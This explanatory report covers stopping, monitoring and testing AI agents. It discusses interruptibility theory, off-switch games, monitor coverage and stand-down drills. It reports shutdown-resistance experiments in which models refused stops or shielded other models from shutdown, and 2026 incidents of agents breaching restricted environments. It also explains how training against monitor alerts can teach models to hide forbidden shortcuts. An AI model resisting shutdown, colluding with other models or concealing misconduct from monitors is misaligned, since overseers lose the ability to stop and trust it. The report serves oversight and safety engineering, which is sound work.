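Ending a process destroys whatever it held only in memory, such as unsaved messages and the list of open connections. Linux and common container systems can freeze a process instead, which stops it from running but preserves its memory for an investigator to copy. But a frozen process may keep part of a database locked, so other users have to wait, and a command it has already sent to another machine will continue.

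The record should also show the interruption. In UK AISI's Inspect, the log marks when the operator sends a message, uses Escape or cancels a run. Without these entries, someone reading the log later might think the agent had stopped by itself. If investigators may need to rerun the model, the company also has to keep it available to them, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack.

Before resuming an agent, the operator needs to check what changed outside its conversation. When somebody presses Escape during a tool call, Inspect adds a result to the conversation that marks the call as cancelled, so the model has a complete history to read. But if the call was a command to delete database records, the database may have carried it out anyway. The model could read "cancelled" and assume that the records still exist, so the operator's next message should give the actual state of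 the database.

An approval can also go out of date. If an engineer approves a deletion on Friday and the agent resumes on Monday, a colleague may have added records to the table over the weekend. The harness should let approvals expire and request approval again when the target has changed.

Sometimes the agent shouldn't continue from where it stopped. In the database example, the conversation still contains the production password and the model's decision to use it, so the agent might make the same mistake again. The company could change the password, return to the state before event 7 and give the agent the correct staging login.

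If the behaviour could recur in other sessions, the company has to deal with the model as well as the session. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and restored only limited access.

### When a stop does harm

Stopping a harmless agent has a cost too. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, L the loss that a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping a harmless agent. A stop is worthwhile on average when

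p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

Suppose the possible loss is $50,000. The table gives the lowest probability of loss that would justify each of three responses, assuming that each would prevent the whole loss.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent for a few minutes | $20 | 0.04% |
| End the task and start again | $500 | 1.0% |
| Break off a migration and take a shop offline | $5,000 | 9.1% |

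In the earlier example with two monitors, 0.9% of the first monitor's alerts were true, compared with 30% of the alerts that the second monitor kept. The company could therefore pause the agent at the first alert and end the task only if the second monitor kept that alert. About 1,000 harmless sessions a day would pause briefly, but if the second monitor could resume them, nobody would have to restart them by hand.

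Pausing an agent is a minor disruption only when its work can wait. Pausing one that is summarising reports delays them by a few minutes, but pausing one that is switching a hospital's records to a backup server could do more harm than the suspected mistake. For tasks like the second, the company should decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop and who can take over.

Failing closed makes sense for Control Room because a halt in research mostly loses time and money. If an agent controlled a power network, cutting off its model without a replacement could be dangerous, so the system should hand over control to a simpler program or a trained person.

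People can also misuse a stop function. UK AISI warns that Inspect's server for connecting to agents has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach it over the network can direct the agents. Companies need to restrict who can send instructions, and they may want stricter limits on resuming than on pausing, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than restarting an agent that is still dangerous.

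### Legal requirements for a stop function

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

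The Act doesn't set a time limit in seconds, but an off switch alone isn't enough to meet its "safe state" requirement. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants would have to consider what happens to half-processed applications when somebody presses the button. If the agent had already sent rejections, those applicants would stay rejected after the halt until a person reviewed their cases.

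These duties will start on the same dates as the logging duties. Control Room is the most detailed public example of a stop function, but the duties will not apply to most of what it does, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down all the copies they controlled, including during training. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

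## How interruption affects what an agent learns

Developers may use the record of a stopped run to train the next version of the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. If a stopped run receives no reward, the model can learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, even when its work there was useful.

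*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it brings a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns that going outside brings little reward.

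### The interrupted trip

Suppose a finished trip earns 1.0 and staying inside earns 0.8, and a person ends half the trips midway, so that they earn nothing. The average trip is then worth

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

A robot that learns from what actually followed its decisions will stay inside if the person stops more than 20% of trips, because the average then falls below 0.8. It doesn't need to know what a stop is to learn this. Staying inside is harmless, but the robot could learn to disable the stop button for the same reason, if it could do that without losing much reward.

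A robot can also value a trip by the best action available once it is outside. Finishing the trip is worth 1.0 and stopping is worth 0, so this robot values going outside at 1.0 and keeps going.

Two standard algorithms differ in just this way. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, and both update it after every step:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

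Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the weight of future rewards. Q-learning takes the maximum over all possible next actions a′, while Sarsa uses the action that actually came next. In the example, stepping outside earns no reward by itself, and γ can be 1 for simplicity, though the proofs need a value slightly below 1. Q-learning always uses 1.0 as the value of the next action. Sarsa uses 1.0 after half the trips and 0 after the other half, so its estimate settles around 0.5.

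Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa doesn't. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action the agent would have chosen, even if a person forced a different one. The robot would have finished the trip, so Safe-Sarsa's estimate also reaches 1.0.

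### What the proof requires

The training data have to record a stop correctly. Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as an action that a person forced on the agent. If the data instead recorded that the robot had carried a box and earned nothing, half the entries for carrying a box would show 0, and Q-learning would also learn a value of 0.5. A log that marks interruptions therefore matters for training as well as for investigations.

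The proof also assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. That creates a difficulty, because a robot that people stop on every trip never finds out what finishing is worth. Some stops therefore have to fail during training. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a stop works with probability

1 − c / log t

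after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of stops would still fail after a million steps. That might be tolerable for a robot in the rain, but not for an agent about to delete customer records. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows the agent's exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could rise faster.

They also assume that the reward is correct, which limits how much the method could help in the database example. If the deletion earned full reward because the agent reported the task as finished, a safely interruptible agent would keep learning that the deletion is rewarded, however often an operator stopped it. Interruptions can't teach such an agent that the deletion was wrong, so somebody has to fix the reward.

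Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which make the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, lists these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes helps. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible therefore gives no assurance that today's coding agents are.

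### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gets more reward for going fast, so it learns to follow too closely. Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road, although his brake still works.

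Whether interrupting one agent distorts what another learns depends partly on what each can observe. Suppose two agents each choose red or blue, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. They have settled on red when an operator starts forcing the second agent to choose blue half the time. If the first agent sees only its own choices, it learns that red now gives an average reward of 0.5. If it sees both agents' choices, it learns that red with red gives 1 and red with blue gives 0, which stays true however often the operator intervenes. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions don't distort learning in agents that observe each other's choices, provided their update rule doesn't depend on interruptions, as in Q-learning.

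One proposal for agents that see only their own actions is to send a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and to drop every step with an interruption from training. This could discard a lot of data. If operators interrupted each of 1,000 agents independently in one step out of 1,000, training would keep only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of the steps.

Dropping interrupted steps is also safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step would have turned out. Suppose half of the warehouse robot's trips would end in damage and a reward of −1, and the person stops exactly those. The remaining trips all earn 1.0, but the average reward would be 0 without the person. Operators normally stop agents because something is going wrong, so removing stopped runs from the data can make a dangerous task look safe.

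### The off-switch game

An agent that can plan might work out in advance that being stopped would prevent it from earning its reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the human does.

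| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

In general, the advantage of letting the human decide is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E stands for the average. Here Δ is 6. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and a robot that was already certain about U would gain nothing by asking.

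The result depends on several assumptions. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, and its probabilities are correct. The human knows what the action is worth and decides accordingly. Asking has no drawbacks, and the robot has no other way of learning what it would learn by asking.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human is informed and gives each side only its own observations. If an event stream shows the engineer "delete old records" without naming the database, the engineer knows no more than the agent does. The action is worth −2 on average, so a sensible engineer always refuses. Asking is then worth 0 instead of 6, and the agent has no incentive to ask.

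People also make mistakes. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 on average, and asking someone who is always right is worth 9.5. If the human decides wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worth

0.95 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 20 × 0.1 = 8.45,

so the robot does slightly better by not asking. Refusals of good actions are responsible for this. A human who approved everything would leave the robot with the same 8.5 as acting alone, so missed errors by themselves never make asking worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

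Developers could make the robot less certain, so that it would defer more often. But a robot that knows very little about what people want can't tell which action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it becomes less useful.

### Carey's objection and the replies

Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's incentive to obey disappears if its reward contains an error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) If a programming mistake turns −20 into +20 in the example above, the robot calculates that the action is worth at least 10 whatever happens, so it concludes that any stop must be a human mistake. A serious error can therefore remove the robot's reason to obey the off switch when people need it most.

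Carey works through a small game in which 10% of robots have such an error. Half of the faulty robots cause a loss of 50, so the average loss across all robots is 2.5. The best possible gain is 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive average result, even with a stop command. If a fixed piece of code makes the robot obey that command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. This advantage can disappear if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works.

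One reply is to make the robot uncertain about its reward function too. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which is far too much to compute. He also considers a proposal by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and keeps deferring unless its model predicts those orders well. That would catch many errors, but a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one would predict the orders perfectly and then carry out the wrong action.

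*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the stop as an emergency command whose value doesn't depend on the task. The agent would then have the same reason to obey even if there were a mistake about the task, as long as the developers had specified the command's value correctly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the difficulty is smaller than such models suggest. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's preferences would take it seriously. He thinks anyone who expects agents to resist such a request needs to show why they would be so badly confused or so indifferent. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't answer Carey's example, which assumes a badly confused robot.

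Thorstad also criticises a method by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its run, but it also gives up rewards that take longer to earn. If a short run could earn 1 and a long one 10, an agent choosing between them at random would average 5.5. In small simulated worlds, Cullen and colleagues' agents did almost as well as possible for any given length of run, but that measure leaves out this loss.

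Carey wants a small module with verified code that can override everything else, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. Stopping points that need no cooperation from the model, such as OpenAI's inference engines, provide something like this override, but they don't ensure that the system has no incentive to remove it.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

According to Thorstad, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when an instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

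Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% with stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment. Either way, small changes to the instructions had a large effect.

That sensitivity suggests that the models may have been unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setup and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. Resistance vanished once the prompt was clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished when the researchers told models that a more capable system would replace them, which would be odd if the models were trying to preserve themselves.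 BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, also favours a mundane explanation, but leaves open whether resistance would return under more pressure.

Live Science reports that Palisade considers ambiguity part of the explanation but not all of it. A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* raises a different objection, that preventing a shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour that worries people, even if the model has no separate wish to survive. Both points can be right. Clearer instructions are an easy fix where they work, but an operator who needs to stop an agent quickly may not have had time to write them.

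None of these experiments shows that interruptions during training caused the resistance. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce it even if nobody had ever interrupted the model.

### Results on models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work. It used 150 tasks and sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten insertion points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers.

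In separate runs, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted false stop requests in files and search results that the agents read. The correct response to these requests was to keep working. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Obeyed a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
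| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When stop requests were unsigned, Fable 5 rarely obeyed false ones but also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all the real requests and most of the false ones. Some refusals are sensible, because a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. Fable 5 obeyed every signed request on these tasks, which is a good reason for companies to sign their stop messages.

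Signatures don't remove the problem entirely. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models sometimes replied that the task came first or was nearly finished. A warning about the token budget could backfire, because a model might take it as a reason to hurry.

The rates are low, but they matter when an operator runs many agents. If an operator sent a stop message to 1,200 agents and 1.4% didn't comply, about 17 would keep working. Biyani and colleagues tested only software work, and they measured only the response to a request that had already arrived, so their figures don't cover attempts to keep a request from being sent.

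Other experiments in 2026 produced much higher rates. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. Dawn Song, whose team ran the tests, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal. Google DeepMind had found that a model's resistance to its own shutdown almost disappeared without such language, and that business customers' prompts hardly ever contain it. Ambiguity about the model's own task therefore explains these results less well than it explains Palisade's. But the scenarios were built to test this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work.

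### Training against a monitor's alerts

A monitor's alerts can affect training in much the same way as stops. If training lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model can increase its reward either by behaving better or by making bad behaviour harder for the monitor to detect.

Suppose a finished task earns 1 and an alert costs 0.5. A forbidden shortcut helps the model finish more tasks.

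| Behaviour | Tasks finished | Runs with an alert | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning states openly | 90% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning doesn't reveal | 90% | 10% | 0.85 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut score lower than honest work, as intended, but the hidden shortcut scores highest. The model can learn to hide the shortcut without planning any deception, because its wording varies from run to run and training reinforces whichever wording happens to trigger fewer alerts. Alerts could fall from 90% of runs to 10% while every run still contained the shortcut, and developers who looked only at alerts would think the problem was nearly solved.

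A larger penalty helps only if the monitor still catches enough cases. If the hidden shortcut triggered alerts in 10% of runs, the penalty would have to exceed 3 for honest work to earn more, and if it triggered them in only 1% of runs, the penalty would have to exceed 30. If honest work also triggered false alerts in 1% of runs, no penalty would be large enough.

Removing flagged runs from the training data is gentler but creates a similar pressure. Of 100 runs that use the open shortcut, 10 would remain, compared with 90 of 100 that use the hidden one. The model would learn mostly from misconduct that the monitor had missed.

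Developers can keep the chain of thought out of the reward and score results that are harder to disguise, such as which database the agent changed. This reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because the same model writes the reasoning and takes the actions, so training on one can change the other.

Teams can also use alerts to find and fix the cause of bad behaviour. For example, if a task is impossible to complete honestly, correcting it removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model anything about the monitor. Teams can add a second monitor that never influences training and makes different mistakes from the first. If alerts from the training monitor fall while the second monitor's stay level, the model may be learning to hide bad behaviour from the training monitor. Releasing whichever finished model triggers the fewest alerts also favours, to some extent, models whose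 bad behaviour the monitor misses, although choosing among five models selects for this far less strongly than millions of training steps do.

Training on runs that an operator stopped needs the same care. If only stopped runs lose their reward, the model learns which actions operators notice. In the database example, training should penalise the connection to the production database by the same amount whether or not an operator stopped the run. This requires someone to review a random sample of the runs that nobody stopped.

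## Measuring and testing the whole arrangement

A company can estimate how many problems its monitors and operators miss by reviewing a random sample of the runs that nobody stopped. It also needs to measure what share of sessions the monitors read, how quickly people act on alerts, and how long a stop takes. Even if the monitors catch every problem in the sessions they read and a stop takes one second, a problem can go unnoticed in a session that no monitor reads, or continue for hours if people are slow to act on an alert.

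### Six measures

The table defines six measures. The first three examples come from the company with 100,000 sessions a day and two monitors. For the others, suppose that the alert about event 9 in the database example appears at 3:45 and the operator orders a pause at 3:50. The harness finishes its current step before pausing, so the deletion still starts at 4:05 and ends at 4:15.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
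|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agent activity that a monitor reads | All 100,000 sessions |
| Share of bad events caught | Bad events that lead to an alert, divided by all bad events | 8.6 of 10 bad sessions |
| Share of alerts that are true | Alerts about real problems, divided by all alerts | 8.6 of 29 alerts |
| Time to detect | From the first unwanted action to the alert | 5 seconds |
| Time to stop | From the alert to the agent's last effect | 30 seconds |
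| Damage after the stop order | Harm the agent does after someone orders a stop | Every deleted customer record |

Both delays look reasonably short, but the pause prevented nothing, and only the last measure shows this. The company should take that measure from the database's log, because the event stream may end when the agent stops. A single delete command does either all of its damage or none. An agent that copies 200 records a second does damage in proportion to the delay, so a stop that took 35 seconds would let it copy another 7,000 records.

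### Estimating the measures when bad events are rare

A company can measure coverage without any bad events by comparing what its monitors read with an independent count of what the agents did. If a provider bills the company for a million model calls and the monitors read 940,000 of them, coverage is 94%.

The share of alerts that are true is also fairly easy to estimate, because somebody has to review the alerts anyway. At 29 alerts a day, the company would have about 200 reviewed alerts after a week. If 30% of them were true, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

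Missed events are much harder to count. Suppose a careful reviewer reads a random 5% of the sessions that the first monitor didn't flag, about 5,000 a day. That monitor misses one bad session a day, or 30 a month, so a month's sample would contain 1.5 of them on average. In about one month in five, it would contain none. As a rule of thumb, if n random cases contain no bad ones, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in a month's 150,000 sampled sessions would therefore still leave room for up to two missed sessions a day. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad session.

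The reviewer would have to be a model, because people spending five minutes on each session would need more than 400 hours a day. The company can get more from the same effort by reading a larger share of risky sessions, such as those that use a production login. It then has to weight each missed session it finds according to how heavily it sampled that group. If it read one ordinary session in 100, each missed session among them would count as about 100.

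Two monitors that work independently offer another estimate. If one finds a bad sessions, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = a × b / m.

If one monitor finds 40 bad sessions, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The monitors found 46 different sessions, so they both missed about four. If the monitors tend to miss the same sessions, their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

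The company can also create bad events for testing. If a monitor catches all n of them, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least a share r of such events when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r.

This takes 29 test events for 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. The result applies only to events like the ones in the test. The company also has to leave out test alerts when it calculates how many alerts are true.

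Test events can also be used to measure detection delays, as long as missed events are counted. If a monitor detects 15 of 20 test events after ten seconds each and misses the other five, its average delay for detected events is ten seconds, but it detects only 75% of all the test events within the 25 seconds between event 9 and event 11.

### What OpenAI's coverage figures count

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the rest coming mainly from custom or local setups. In October, CNA reported that outside reviewers had examined the system as it stood in July. They estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5, or a comparable or stronger model, was eligible for monitoring.

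Both figures can be correct, because they describe different traffic at different times and "eligible" traffic isn't necessarily monitored. The evaluations in which the attack on Hugging Face began show more clearly how much the definition matters. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on them. They also didn't count as coding traffic, so the March figure could be accurate without covering them.

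OpenAI has since described its coverage differently. The table's August entry comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the October entries from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and the November entries from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| 2026 | Activity | Coverage |
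|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding traffic | 99.9% |
| August | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | All, as a requirement |
| October | Reinforcement learning and evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All |
| October | Workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most |
| November | Internal deployments that use tools | All |
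| November | Internal and external deployments in general | Most |

"Most" could mean 51% or 99%, so these statements don't show whether coverage outside the fully monitored groups has improved.

Measured coverage also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a company monitors 999 short sessions with four tool calls each but misses one 25-hour session with a tool call every ten seconds. It covers 99.9% of its sessions but only 31% of its tool calls. A company should therefore report coverage both by session and by tool call, and report it separately for irreversible actions.

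Coverage also limits how many bad events the monitors can catch. Monitors that catch 90% of the bad events in the activity they read will catch 85% of all bad events at 94% coverage and 68% at 75% coverage. These figures assume that bad events are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. Bad events may be more common in unmonitored activity, because unusual setups are often both hard to monitor and poorly controlled.

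### Four incidents from 2026

| Incident | First unwanted action | Detection | Who detected it | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal agent | March, day unknown | After two hours of exposure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | Probably June, day unknown | Unknown; OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | July, more than 30 hours before the breach; exact time unknown | Warning signs about a month earlier; time of the first alert to the attack unknown | Accounts differ | Hugging Face contained the attack; time unknown |
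| OpenAI's training run | 20 September, hour unknown | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors | By hand, about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert |

The September incident is the only one whose delays can be separated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) give times that add up to at most 168 minutes, 89% of which came after a person had acknowledged the alert. A monitor that worked instantly would have saved at most 15 minutes.

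People saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face but misjudged them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet about a month before the attack. On-call staff later decided the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes in its incident report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A company should therefore record both when an alert arrived and when somebody first understood it.

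It is unclear who first detected the attack. In its preliminary account, as BTW Media summarises it, OpenAI says its own security staff noticed unusual activity and notified Hugging Face, but it also credits Hugging Face with detecting and containing the attack.

The 84 days in the Medicare case are the time until OpenAI told Australia about the breach, which OpenAI may have detected much sooner. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives that figure and also mentions a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which nobody detected for 72 days. Outsiders can't change passwords or warn customers until they know about a breach, so the time until somebody tells them can matter more to them than the time to detect it.

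These four cases can't provide a rate of incidents, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which something could have gone wrong for these systems. An incident also appears in such a table only if a company detects and discloses it. Three of the four cases involve OpenAI, which could mean that it had more incidents or disclosed more of them. The listed delays are probably shorter than is typical, because an incident that stays hidden for two years can't be on the list yet.

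Even the number of known incidents depends on who counts them. A TechRadar contributor who co-founded the security company Mitiga says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, but his own count is over 80.

Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that an unnamed AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, a figure taken from an article sponsored by a security company. That is 4.3 per 100,000, but with only six incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.3. The figure includes only incidents that the laboratory noticed, and it comes from evaluations rather than ordinary work.

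### Injecting known faults

Real incidents are rare and poorly documented, so a company has to produce its own. In fault injection, the tester causes a fault on purpose and so knows what went wrong and when.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds faults to an existing group of agents. A developer marks the points where agents exchange messages or call tools and models. The tool records a normal run as an OpenTelemetry trace. The developer then writes a rule, such as "delay the planner's message to the coder by one second", and runs the same task again. The two traces have the same structure, so they are easier to compare.

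| Where the fault occurs | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Sending a message to another agent | Delay, loss, shortened message |
| Receiving a message | Delay, loss |
| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed result |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed reply |

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried the tool on a simple pair of agents and on ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test software together. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each without a fault, with a one-second delay in the planning phase's first model call, and with a one-second delay in a message from the planner to the coder. They measured the amplification,

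A = (running time with the fault − normal running time) / injected delay.

| System | Delayed step | Mean A | Median A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pair | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Simple pair | Message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, a one-second delay came with an average slowdown of 48 or 59 seconds, depending on the kind of delay. Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute this to the delay spreading through later messages and model calls. Chance could also explain it, because the agents can take different steps each time. If two normal runs differ by a minute, dividing that minute by a one-second delay gives an amplification of 60. The means are far above the medians, so a few very slow runs must account for much of the effect. Which kind of delay has the larger effect depends on whether one compares means or medians.

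The paper doesn't report how much the normal runs varied. A useful test would be to compare two sets of normal runs as if one contained a delay. If this also gave values around 50, the injected delay would explain little. This matters for monitoring because a harness that holds a tool call for a safety check also delays it, and a short check might slow some groups of agents far more than expected.

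The experiment didn't test any monitors, and the faults the tool injects are technical failures, not bad decisions by a model. To test for the mistake in the database example, a company would have to replace the model's reply in event 8 with a prepared one that chooses the production login. It would also have to hide the tool's labels, which mark each affected span as containing an injected fault, because a monitor could get a perfect score just by reading them.

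### Replaying sessions and planting test events

A replay sends the recorded events of a past session through the current monitors. It takes little effort and uses real behaviour. The events should arrive at their original speed and pass through the whole pipeline, because a test that reads a finished file leaves out the delays from batching.

The Tribune reports that OpenAI believes the early alert in its replay of the Hugging Face attack would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services. The replay supports the claim that the alert would have come early, but it didn't test how quickly staff would respond, and staff accounted for most of the delay in September. The 30 hours or more between the alert and the breach would probably still have been enough, but the replay can't establish that.

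Developers who use past incidents to improve a monitor also need to set some aside for testing. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the monitor detects the incidents used to improve it.

A test event planted in live work can also test the people. A canary is a planted item that no legitimate task needs, such as a fake login that opens an empty database. In the database example, the company could add such a login to the configuration file and set an alarm that goes off only when someone uses it, so that reading the file is not enough to trigger it. This would catch an agent that tries every password it finds, but not one that happens to choose the real production login.

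The company can also have a test program make a harmless connection to a dummy database that its records label as production. If the company runs this test at random times, it learns how long alerts take at night and at weekends. Operators shouldn't know in advance which alerts are tests, but somebody needs a list of them so that nobody shuts down a real service in response. Frequent tests make operators more alert than usual, so results from a busy week of testing may overstate how well they normally respond.

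### Cutting the event feed

A tester can check how the arrangement handles a broken feed by disconnecting the harness from the collector while an agent is working, then repeating the test with connections further along the pipeline. The operator's screen should soon show the agent's state as unknown, and the harness should hold irreversible actions. After the connection returns, the numbered events should arrive without gaps or duplicates.

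The tester should also remove one type of event, such as database connections, while everything else continues. OpenAI's audit logs were missing for months after a fault of this kind, so a test that only ever cuts off the whole feed would be too easy.

### Stand-down drills with agents working together

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill as a check that an agent told to stop has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. It argues that organisations should run these drills with agents working as a team, and cites the roughly 1,200 supposedly separate agents that communicated before the attack on Hugging Face.

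If each agent stops correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, ten agents all stop in 95% of drills, but 1,200 agents all stop in only 0.2%. Testing one agent alone also misses failures that arise when agents work together. For example, a second agent may notice that the first has stopped and restart it, or take over its unfinished job.

A realistic drill includes a sub-agent, a background script and a scheduled job. After the stop order, the tester looks for activity in the network records, the list of running processes and the logs of the systems the agents use, because an agent's message that it has stopped isn't sufficient evidence.

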